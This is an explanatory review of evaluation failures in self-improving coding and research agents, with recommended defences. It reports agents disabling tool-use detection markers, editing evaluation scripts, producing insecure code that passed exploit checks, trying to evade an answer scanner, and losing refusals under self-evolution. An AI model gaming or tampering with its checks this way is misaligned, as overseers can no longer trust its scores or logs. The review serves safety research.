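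Hiding them did not stop node 114 because the markers came from code that the agent could edit. The agent could also infer from the instruction to leave the markers alone that they mattered. An agent could even have disabled the check by accident. If 2% of edits happened to remove the markers, a search with 150 edits would have a 95% chance of producing at least one agent without them, and the evaluator would give that agent a high score.

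We can't tell from the edit whether the language model was trying to fool the evaluator. A programmer tidying the code might have made the same change, and the new record kept the information about real tool use. The motive makes no difference to the search, just as Ofria's organisms evolved a way past his test without knowing that he was testing them.

A safer design would use a program outside the agent's code to record tool use, then compare the agent's claims with that record. The evaluator could also treat a log without markers as invalid, as Poudel and colleagues did with cache policies that kept the wrong number of tokens. Researchers could test the detector by inserting a false tool call into each agent's run. If the evaluator did not report it, they would know that the detector had stopped working for that agent.

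The usual selection rule excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, presumably because they have nothing left to improve. If the researchers applied it in this study, node 114 could not have become a parent. That would have been lucky, since an agent whose hack earned a slightly lower score could have had many descendants.

### What the lineage records revealed

The archive let the researchers see node 114's ancestors, their scores and the exact lines that changed at each step. They had only two edits to read, so they could find the cause easily. Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the hack quickly. It also says that agents removed the markers "in some cases", which suggests that node 114 was not the only one.

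The record was trustworthy because the search program maintained the archive. Node 114 could change its log of tool use but could not erase the evidence of the change.

However, people read the record only after the agent had produced the hack. The researchers monitored scores and code changes during their experiments, but the system tested new agents and added them to the archive without waiting for approval. Node 114's perfect score also gave the researchers an obvious reason to look at it. If the same edit had raised the score to only 1.5, they might have had no reason to read it.

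The researchers reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the experiments on coding tasks. The code repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* links to the language models' logs, so outsiders can check this. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit the system's main runs. The model flagged 166 problems, with at least one in 63.1% of iterations. About 30% of the problems were in code that records results or decisions. The best agents at the end of the runs had an average of 3.5 flagged problems, some of which had entered their lineages in the first ten iterations.

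These figures do not mean that most of the edits were reward hacks, because Wang and colleagues define tampering broadly. They count any edit that breaks an obligation such as keeping records accurate and complete, even if it does not raise the agent's score and the agent intends no harm.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by inserting tampering edits and similar but harmless ones into real code changes. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If each harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, a clean change with ten such edits would have a 48% chance of being flagged. The true figure is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering more than most real edits do. Even so, the audit gives good reason to examine the original runs more closely, especially the problems that reached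 the best agents.

### Auditing thousands of changes

The main experiment produced only 80 agents, but a larger search could produce thousands. The table shows the estimated cost of auditing 10,000 changes, based on the cost per example in the accuracy test.

| Auditor | Tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of 10,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $940 |
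| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $1,350 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $19 |

These costs are small next to the roughly $22,000 the researchers spent on a single SWE-bench run. Checking the auditor's findings is the harder part. Luna reported an average of 1.18 problems per iteration in the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs. At that rate, 10,000 changes would produce 11,800 findings, and a person who took five minutes on each would need about 980 hours.

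Reading only the winner's lineage is much faster. If the winner were 20 edits from the initial agent, there would be about 24 findings to check, which would take two hours. But reading only that lineage would miss hacks on other branches, and any agent in the archive might become a parent later. A reasonable compromise would be to read the lineage of every agent that sets a new best score, plus a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the archive carried a hack, a sample of 300 agents would have a 95% chance of including at least one agent with a hack, though the reader would still have to recognize it.

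*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording each self-modification as an event, so that a person can replay a run as it was before the change and see where the behaviour diverges. This could help reviewers catch edits that look harmless, such as replacing markers with a tidier record. The paper does not test the idea on a self-improving agent.

Newer systems let agents change more of the process. *Hyperagents*, by the lead developer of the Darwin Gödel Machine and her colleagues (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), describes a system in which agents can also edit the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents built performance trackers and wrote notes for later generations. These notes helped, but a false note could mislead an agent's descendants in the same way that an invented test result misled the agent that wrote it.

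The evaluator stayed fixed in these experiments, but in one of them the newest agent could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average test score in that experiment was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, and the differences were not statistically significant. One rule the agents wrote included a "recency bonus". If the bonus favoured new agents, it favoured the agent applying the rule, which was always the newest in the archive. The bonus may simply help the search, but an auditor would need to check whether agents were using the rule to favour themselves.

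Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them. They also argue that safety will increasingly depend on how well the evaluation measures what people want, not only on whether people can see how the system works. Node 114 supports this, because its edit was fully visible and the evaluator still gave the node the highest score.

### Using the same loop to improve safety

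The developers ran all the agents' code in isolated environments with strict time limits and restricted web access. They also let the agents edit only their own Python code. These measures reduce the damage a bad edit can do, but they could not stop node 114, which only needed to edit its own code.

The researchers argue that self-improvement could also make agents safer if the score rewarded properties such as honesty or transparency. Node 96 is some evidence for this, since its lineage partly fixed a real problem. But node 114, which disabled the detector, scored higher, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen it. Scores that reward the absence of bad behaviour are especially vulnerable to this, because an agent that behaves well and an agent with a broken detector can get the same score.

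The researchers suggest giving such a system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their own study shows that both the evaluator's code and the evidence it reads must be protected from the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) instead lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator can take over only after a check against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. For false tool use, a log kept outside the agents' code could provide those answers.

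## Harmony Harness: a perfect safety score for insecure code

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggested that self-improvement could make agents safer if the score rewarded safety. In October 2026, researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University published a search that rewards safety in coding agents. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves an agent's harness toward two objectives, code that works and code that resists attack. One version of the search scored 100% on both, but the code was not secure.

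### Working code and secure code as separate objectives

The main experiments used SecRepoBench, where an agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and a known exploit, which the agent never sees, checks whether it is secure. The joint score is the share of tasks on which the code passes both checks. Yu and colleagues used 30 tasks for the search and held out 60 more, half with crash types that also appear in the search tasks and half with types that don't. They also ran experiments on BaxBench, where agents write complete server applications.

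The simplest way to pursue two objectives is to add them up with weights. Suppose a harness scores 70% on both working code and secure code, and an edited version scores 80% on working code and 62% on secure code. With equal weights, the total rises from 70 to 71, so the search accepts the edit even though security has fallen by eight points. The search will accept any loss in security that comes with a slightly larger gain in working code.

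Harmony Harness divides the problem into several subproblems, each with its own weights, and keeps the best harness found for each. It does not add the two objectives up. It ranks harnesses by their largest weighted shortfall, and the lowest value wins:

shortfall = max(λ₁(z₁ − f), λ₂(z₂ − s))

Here f and s are the harness's scores for working and secure code, z₁ and z₂ are the best scores any harness has reached so far, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ add to 1. If the best scores so far are both 80%, then with equal weights the original harness in the example has a shortfall of 5 and the edited one has a shortfall of 9, so the search rejects the edit. In a subproblem that puts a weight of 0.75 on working code, the shortfalls are 7.5 and 4.5, so the search accepts the edit. The population can therefore keep a harness that specializes in working code without letting it displace the balanced one.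 At the end, the researchers choose the harness whose weaker score on the search tasks is highest.

On the search tasks, a weighted sum reached 73.3% for secure code and 70.0% for working code, while Harmony Harness reached 93.3% and 76.7%. The original harness had scored 56.7% for secure code, so the weighted sum improved security overall but stopped improving it sooner than Harmony Harness did.

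Yu and colleagues do not compare these selection rules on held-out tasks, and there is some reason to doubt that the rule improves scores much there. In a run that used the subproblems without the rest of the system, the two best harnesses on held-out tasks with familiar crashes scored 63.3% and 60.0% for working code and 63.3% and 66.7% for secure code. Neither beat the original harness, which scored 73.3% for working code and 66.7% for secure code on those tasks in the main comparison. Another part of the system, a planner that chooses a sequence of steps for each task, clearly helped. Adding it raised the joint score on held-out tasks from 58.3% to 76.7%.

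### 100% on every measure

In one variant, the language model that edits the harness could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not lower the share of working code. On the 30 search tasks, the search reached 100% for working code, secure code and both together, compared with a joint score of 46.7% for the original harness. Yu and colleagues then read the winning agent's logs and found that the code it wrote was not secure.

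The paper doesn't explain how this code got past the exploits, but error messages from earlier attempts could have given the search enough information. For example, if an exploit sends 300 bytes to a 256-byte buffer, an edit to the harness could tell the agent to reject inputs of exactly 300 bytes. That would block the exploit, but an attacker could still overflow the buffer by sending 301 bytes.

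Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule for relying on scores from the same tasks the search was optimizing for. This is probably not the whole explanation, since their main method also uses scores from those tasks to accept harnesses. The failed variant changed both the feedback and the rule, so an experiment that changed one at a time would be more informative. Yu and colleagues also say that none of the security carried over to new tasks, but they give no held-out scores for this harness.

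### Fitting the tasks and editing the evaluator

A search can get a misleading score by writing facts about its tasks into the harness. Yu and colleagues repeatedly saw this when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on SecRepoBench. One agent was written as if every vulnerability were an out-of-bounds read in code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another included a list of fixes that worked only for out-of-bounds writes. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the agents to survive.

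Yu and colleagues' defence is an editing step called "generalize", which looks for details that apply only to the current benchmark. It can replace such a detail with an instruction to look up the information while working, or move it to a folder that the agent loads only for that benchmark. They credit this step with keeping similar shortcuts out of their own runs. They tested it on only six search tasks, and in each of two comparisons the best harness solved one more task with the step than without it. This is little evidence about transfer, which the step is meant to improve. Held-out tasks are a more direct defence, because a rule that fits only the search tasks should fail on them.

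A search can also change the files that compute the score. When Yu and colleagues tested this by removing their protections, the agent edited the evaluation script and got 100% on every measure. Normally, each evaluation runs in an isolated container that has no network access and never includes the solutions or the held-out tasks. The language model can rewrite the whole harness, but the system saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests before each edit and restores them before the next evaluation.

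The harness also contains its own small tests, which the language model can edit. The model could hide a failure by deleting the test, so the system checks that every test in the parent still exists in the child. When the model diagnoses a failure, it must quote at least 24 characters from a real log file. If the quotation doesn't match after one retry, the system ignores the diagnosis.

All the protections for the scoring files were in place when the search produced its perfect score for insecure code. These protections stop a search from rewriting the evaluator, but not from finding code that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

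### Keeping the evaluator out of sight

Restoring files prevents tampering, but a search that can read the evaluator may still learn too much about the tests. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this by running three program searches with and without access to the evaluator's source code, which contained the fixed test cases. The task was to write a program that filters noise from signals.

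| Search system | Score gain from access, original tests | Score gain from access, new kinds of signal |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.129 | 0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.081 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | 0.070 | −0.020 |
| Average | 0.093 | 0.009 |

About nine-tenths of the average gain disappeared on new kinds of signal. The single-agent system kept half its gain, perhaps because the source code also described the task and the scoring rule. On a circle-packing problem with one fixed case to solve, access changed the score by less than 1%. Hiding test cases therefore matters most when a program has to work on new inputs.

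In *Evo-Bench*, a model called the evolver rewrites the harness. It can see the expected answers for 160 tasks, but it can't access the scoring program or the final test. A separate, fixed model does the tasks, using a read-only copy of the harness and a version of each task without the answer. After the evolver chooses its final harness, the scoring program tests that harness on 448 other tasks without giving the evolver any feedback.

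Some tasks require web searches, so the benchmark cannot cut off the internet. Instead, it scans retrieved pages for known answer keys and gives a score of zero if a key reaches the working model. A language model also reads the full logs for attempts to get around the scanner. It found such attempts only in runs with the evolver MiniMax M3, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero.

The best evolver, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on the held-out tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 that human-built harnesses scored. Each evolver had only one run, but gains of this size are unlikely to be noise, because scores on the visible tasks varied by 2.2 points when one evolver submitted identical code three times. Most of the improvement came from web search tasks, for which the original harness had no specialized tools. The best gain on office tasks was 3.3 points.

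### How much security carried over

To compare search methods, Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's released code with the two objectives combined into one score. They also ran Meta-Harness, which rewrites the whole harness after summarizing earlier results. The table shows each method's security gain over the original harness in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, new tasks, familiar crashes | SecRepoBench, new tasks, unfamiliar crashes | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar tasks |
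|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, working code only | 3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 | 3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, secure code only | 13.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | 16.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, combined score | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | 36.6 | 26.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 10.7 |

On SecRepoBench, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 points on the search tasks but nothing on new tasks, whether or not their crash types were familiar. If its agents had only learned which crash types to expect, they should have improved on new tasks with familiar types, so their shortcuts were probably narrower. Harmony Harness kept 55% of its own gain on tasks with unfamiliar crash types.

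Each SecRepoBench set has only 30 tasks, so a gain of 20 points amounts to six tasks. A larger test used CWEval, which has 357 tasks in five programming languages. A harness evolved on BaxBench wrote secure code on 89.4% of them, compared with 73.9% for the unevolved model working in a single attempt with Anthropic's Claude Code. The share of working code fell from 91.9% to 89.9%. The comparison did not equalize the two agents' effort, but the result makes it unlikely that the harness had only memorized its search tasks.

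### The best of many candidates

A search can overstate its progress even if no candidate has a shortcut. Suppose that 100 candidates each have a 50% chance of passing any task, and that the search scores each of them on 30 tasks. The average score will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9.1 percentage points

The best of 100 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The exact expected best score is 21.8 out of 30 tasks, or about 73%. On 30 new tasks, the same candidate would pass 15 on average, or 50%. The candidate is no better than the others, so the 23-point difference comes entirely from choosing the highest score.

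The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks. With 1,000 candidates, the best score would be about 79%. With 100 candidates and 300 tasks, it would be about 57%. In a real search, candidates resemble their parents and all attempt the same tasks, some of which nearly every candidate passes or fails. Their scores therefore vary less by chance than in this example, and the inflation is usually smaller.

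Chance alone cannot explain the perfect score for insecure code. A harness with an independent 46.7% chance of success on each task would pass all 30 about once in eight billion attempts. The search must have found something that worked on those tasks.

Testing the winner on new tasks removes the selection effect only if nobody uses the result to choose a different winner. Yu and colleagues report held-out joint scores of 50.0%, 58.3% and 56.7% for the best harnesses of three successive generations, before they added the planner. They cite the highest score as evidence of improvement, which brings back a little of the same bias. The three results are still useful for monitoring. Between the second and third generations, security rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on familiar crashes but fell from 63.3% to 50.0% on unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with the search beginning to overfit, although the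 fall was only four tasks.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average gain from harness evolution when the search and final test used different tasks. They split Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. Across three language models, the average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

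They also compared harness evolution with trying each task several times and using the tests to recognize a success. The original harness solved 67.6% of the tasks in a single attempt and an average of 82.0% with five attempts per task. Harness evolution solved 79.0% when a success with any of its five harnesses counted, but only 69.7% when it had to choose one harness for all tasks. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from having several chances at each task.

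These results are compatible with the large gains on Evo-Bench. Its designers chose tasks because better harnesses had performed better on them, whereas a basic harness is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. Wang and colleagues also found large gains in video games, where agents have to learn unfamiliar rules and receive detailed feedback.

### When held-out tasks share the same flaw

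A held-out test cannot reveal an evaluator error that affects every task. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes a search that writes instructions, called skills, for an agent. On spreadsheet tasks, an earlier version of the system found that the evaluator read the value stored beside each formula without recalculating it. The search wrote a skill that told the agent to repair the formulas but never recalculate them. If held-out tasks had used the same evaluator, this skill could have raised their scores too. The current evaluator recalculates every formula.

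The tasks can also share a pattern unrelated to the skill the benchmark is meant to test. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the statements that give a table's units appear directly above the table. A harness with instructions to look there will do well on held-out questions from the same documents but may fail on documents with a different layout.

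To find such shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues use a second language model, the Challenger. After each change to the harness, the Challenger tries to make the improvement disappear by altering how the benchmark presents the tasks. It might reorder the fields in a tool's output, for example, but it can't change the questions or correct answers. Automatic checks enforce this, and tests on fresh tasks confirm that the improvement shrinks. Later harnesses must keep most of their gain under both the original and the altered presentation.

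Zhu and colleagues compared their method with HarnessEvolve on 21 held-out software tasks. HarnessEvolve gained 8.57 percentage points over the initial harness with the original formatting, but only 3.81 after the formatting was changed. Their own method's gain fell from 11.43 points to 10.48. The evidence is limited, since HarnessEvolve's loss equals one task out of 21, but it shows how a conventional held-out test could overstate an improvement.

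In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a language model judge rejects edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness or add too many examples. These checks suit memorized answers, but a habit that depends on the benchmark's formatting contains no answer for the judge to find.

### Testing a judge with planted flaws

Harmony Harness also uses a language model as a judge to detect overfitted edits. The judge receives the change from parent to child and the stated reason for it, and gives a risk score from 0 to 1. The system rejects the child if the score exceeds a threshold. Yu and colleagues do not show the judge the failures that prompted the edit, because almost any edit looks reasonable as a response to a real failure.

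They designed a test of this judge that uses five real harnesses. They make copies of each harness, each with one planted change, so the judge's score for a copy can be compared directly with its score for the original. The changes include 11 kinds of overfitting in three tiers, and harmless changes that look suspicious.

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Tier 1, visible in the text | A special repair that applies only if the project is called "libpng" |
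| Tier 2, visible in the structure | A number of retries chosen because it gives the best score on the search tasks |
| Tier 3, a matter of judgement | A rule of thumb that suits the mix of crashes in the search tasks but is wrong in general |
| Harmless but suspicious | A tool named after the benchmark that would work anywhere |

The harmless changes matter because a judge that rejected everything would catch every planted flaw. People can't be sure from reading the code whether these changes or those in the third tier will generalize, so Yu and colleagues plan to run these harnesses on both the search tasks and the held-out tasks. A planted flaw counts as overfitting only if it raises the search score without raising the held-out score.

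The paper describes the test in detail but reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well the judge works. The test would also be small. Even if the judge caught all five copies of one flaw, that result would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 55%. Like Ofria's filter, the judge could also select for the flaws it misses.

Wang and colleagues, who audited the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, used a similar paired design and did publish their results. The weakest of the eight language models they tested without special training, Gemini 3.7 Flash, located only 24.8% of the planted tampering, though it almost never gave a false alarm. Yu and colleagues built Harmony Harness with the closely related Gemini 3.6 Flash, and their judge belongs to the same model family. Tampering is not the same as overfitting, so the figure may not apply to their judge, but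 it is a good reason to measure how much overfitting the judge misses before trusting it when it reports none. Yu and colleagues also plan to try a judge from another family, in case a model tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

### Why diversity stays out of selection

Keeping harnesses for different subproblems does not guarantee that they behave differently. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of convergence in 137 harness versions from 34 runs on BaxBench. They broke each version into small fragments of text and code structure and calculated the distance between two versions as

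distance = 1 − (fragments in both) / (fragments in either)

If two versions have 100 fragments each and share 90, their distance is 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18. The researchers combined three such distances, one based on short sequences of words and symbols, one on code structure and one on whole lines.

Grouping versions linked by distances of 0.05 or less produced nine groups, while a limit of 0.001 produced 112. The number of different designs therefore depends heavily on the limit chosen. The collection also included unfinished steps between one harness and the next, which resembled each other.

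Only 31 of the versions had scores. Across the 465 pairs of these, the correlation between code distance and score difference was 0.03, so harnesses with very different code were hardly more likely to score differently than harnesses with similar code. Noisy scores could hide a weak relationship, but some pairs with a measured code distance of zero had very different scores. A small edit can break a harness or remove an important check, and completely rewording a prompt may change nothing.

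For this reason, the diversity measures never enter selection. If a search rewarded code distance, rewriting text at random could raise the measure even if the agents' behaviour was converging. Yu and colleagues calculate code distance with a separate program that reads the files after a run and cannot send anything back to the search. They suggest recording it after every generation alongside the held-out scores, without using it to choose parents. People would also have to avoid restarting a search until the measure looked good, since that would be selecting on it in practice.

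Measures of behaviour would be more useful than measures of code. One evolved harness planned seven different workflows across 28 tasks, but the code measures counted it as a single design. Yu and colleagues suggest comparing the workflows that harnesses plan, the tools they use and the tasks they pass. Two harnesses that each pass 15 of 30 tasks have the same score even if they pass completely different ones, so only the individual results would show the difference.

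## Tracking unselected behaviour along a lineage: AIDE² and studies of misevolution

Researchers can keep a test of behaviour out of selection, as they can a measure of code distance. They choose a behaviour that the search does not score, measure it in the starting agent, and repeat the measurement on later agents in the lineage. Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, did this for reward hacking in a search called AIDE², which it published in September 2026. The agents became less prone to reward hacking. Studies of other self-improving agents have mostly found that behaviour got worse.

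### Two loops and two scores

AIDE² searches over the harness of a research agent. As *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* explains, an inner loop tests each agent. The agent receives some code and a measurable target, and keeps editing the code until it has spent a fixed budget. It sees only a public score for each edit and finally submits one solution, which the evaluator scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over T tasks:

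g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r_priv(x̂ₜ)

Here x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a submits for task t. The tasks involve training models, solving combinatorial problems and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, Weco AI's production agent, which people developed over two years, reads the earlier agents and their grades and proposes a new version of the best one so far. The new version becomes the parent of later ones only if it gets a higher grade. AIDE² therefore stores every agent but, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, creates new versions only from the best one.

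An agent in the inner loop cannot directly optimize the score that decides whether it survives. This made a difference in practice, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the search rejected had beaten the leader on the public score. However, the private data are hidden only from the agents under test. The production agent sees the grades, so a long search could still overfit to them.

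The main run took eight days and produced 100 agents, including the first. Seven rewrites set a new best grade, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent scored 0.749. The researchers then tested three agents from the lineage on tasks not used in the search.

| Agent | Kernel pairs with reward hacking | Programming contests | Machine learning competitions | Research codebases | Weather model |
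|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 of 38 (55%) | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Step 47 | 15 of 38 (39%) | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Step 85 | 12 of 38 (32%) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Production agent | 15 of 38 (39%) | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

### How solid is the fall in reward hacking?

The kernel test follows the design of Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench*, which compares a kernel's speed by itself with its effect on training a whole network. Each of the 38 pairs combines a kernel with one of three networks. A pair counts as reward hacking if the kernel, run by itself, is more than 1.02 times as fast as PyTorch, but in training either keeps less than half of that speed-up or crashes.

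As in the earlier kernel tests, some of the kernels counted as hacks may be legitimate. Under this definition, an agent that speeds up fewer kernels also has fewer chances to hack, so the rate could fall without any change in how the agent treats the score.

The researchers give no error bars for these rates. If the pairs were independent, the fall of 24 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, so it would only just exceed sampling noise. The final agent differs from the production agent by three pairs, well within that noise.

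Since every agent faced the same pairs, comparing the agents pair by pair would be more informative. If nine pairs stopped being hacks and no new hacks appeared, the change would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). But the totals would be the same if all 21 original hacks disappeared and 12 new ones appeared, which could easily happen by chance (p ≈ 0.16).

A larger set of kernels would still cover only one lineage. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, and the researchers later ran six shorter searches starting from the step-47 agent. They tested none of the agents from these eight runs for reward hacking. Weco AI was also studying its own system, so an outside replication would be valuable.

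### What might have caused it

The researchers say they cannot tell which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is an instruction that the final agent adds to every prompt for writing code, which says that private data will decide the score and that the language model should prefer robust solutions. The final agent also spreads its attempts over five strategies, including "robust_simple", instead of always improving the current best solution. Another new rule penalizes solutions whose scores stand out from those of other leading solutions. When the researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose, although it sounds like a defence against reward hacking.

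The grade probably favoured the instruction, because an agent that overfits to public scores does badly on private data. Overfitting to a public score is also close to what the kernel test measures, so the search probably selected against something very similar to reward hacking, even though it never measured reward hacking. Removing the instruction from the final agent and repeating the kernel test would show how much the instruction mattered.

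One rewrite also changed how an evaluation worked. The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases if any one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The researchers note that the search repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it. That is encouraging, but the agent's code could evidently affect the agent's scoring, so a harmful edit could have too. The patch may also explain part of the rise in the grade.

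Testing the other five agents that took the lead might show when the rate fell, but 38 pairs are too few to measure small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two agents, the researchers would need about 1,500 independent tasks per agent.

### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

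| What changed | How it changed | Population? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | In Absolute Zero, one model sets itself coding tasks and trains on them | No | Safety scores fell for every model tested |
| Memory | A coding agent stores strategies from earlier work | No | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | An agent makes a tool for one task and reuses it on a riskier one | No | Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average |
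| Workflow | AFlow, a tree search, tries different workflows | Yes | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The tool experiment has no "before" measurement, so it shows a danger of reusing tools but not a change over time. Only AFlow chose among competing designs. It ran for 20 iterations and scored workflows on ordinary programming problems, where refusing harmful requests does not affect the score.

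The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them in a step that tended to select the most detailed. When the workflow was asked for malicious code, this step selected a working program over one that only printed a simulation. This resembles trait hitchhiking, because combining several answers can help with ordinary problems and also makes refusals rarer.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the fall in refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, three independent attempts will all be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so other changes to the workflow may have contributed. Still, the design that the search found may itself have weakened the refusals, and an engineer who added the same step by hand might have seen a similar fall.

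Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each part except the agents' self-made tools, but none fully solved the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's combining step raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to only 13.1%.

### When to repeat the tests

Two experiments by Shao and colleagues show why testing only before and after a search may not be enough. In the first, they trained Absolute Zero models for 200 steps, tested their safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. In the second, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had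 granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. The regular tests had narrowed the search for the cause to those ten rounds.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a third pattern. Agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and every 20 steps the researchers measured how often attacks on them succeeded. The success rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. A developer who began testing after the first few dozen steps might have seen a steady rate and concluded that nothing was changing.

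The starting agent's failures also need counting, since even an agent that never changes will sometimes behave badly. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure to see whether self-improvement makes them less safe, compares self-improving agents with unchanged ones. The self-improving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged agents had 833 in the same number (24%). The difference is too large to be sampling noise if the attempts were roughly independent. But the benchmark targets situations likely to cause trouble, so it does not show how often ordinary self-improvement makes agents less safe.

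### ANCHOR: comments from a second model

A developer can also try to correct the drift while it happens. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an external language model to two self-training systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In both, a model proposes tasks, solves them and learns from an automatic check of the answers. The external model reads the tasks, reasoning, answers and results. It points out problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the trained model's instructions for the next step. Both systems update their models directly rather than selecting from a population.

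To check whether any safety instructions would work as well, Shi and colleagues also trained models with a fixed safety prompt. The table shows three of the six models. "Attacks" is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and "resistance" is the share of 41 test cases in which the model did not follow a misleading pattern in its memory.

| System and model | Measure | Before training | Self-training | With fixed prompt | With ANCHOR |
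|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Coder-7B | Attacks | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Absolute Zero, Coder-7B | Resistance | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| R-Zero, 4B | Attacks | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| R-Zero, 4B | Resistance | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero, 8B | Attacks | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| R-Zero, 8B | Resistance | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

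ANCHOR beat the fixed prompt in 25 of 30 comparisons of safety, coding and mathematics. On the resistance test, its advantage was only one or two cases for the four Absolute Zero models, but six and 12 cases for R-Zero.

The resistance results call for some caution because the external model's instructions describe the failure that the test measures. They warn against unnecessary compensation to please users, with refunds as an example, and the test's service cases reward needless refunds. A fairer test would use a kind of reward hacking that the instructions do not mention.

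ANCHOR made training steps up to 16% longer, but that figure doesn't reflect the hardware it used. For all but the largest model, the external model occupied four of the server's eight graphics processors, as many as training and evaluation together. Reviewing only 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit. In a population-based search, the computation needed for review would also grow with the number of candidates reviewed.

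### EvoAudit: gains and losses behind an average

ANCHOR concerns how a model works, but an average score can also hide which abilities a lineage has lost. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 16 lineages, using four methods of harness search, two harnesses and two benchmarks. One benchmark has customer service tasks for a bank, and the other has command-line tasks. The starting and final agents each attempted every task eight times.

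Each of the 16 final agents solved some tasks that its starting agent had never solved, but never solved some tasks that its starting agent had solved. In one of the banking lineages, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

Chance alone can produce some of this turnover. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents attempted 20 such tasks, the second would appear to gain about five tasks and lose about five. Testing the starting agent twice would show how much turnover to expect without evolution.

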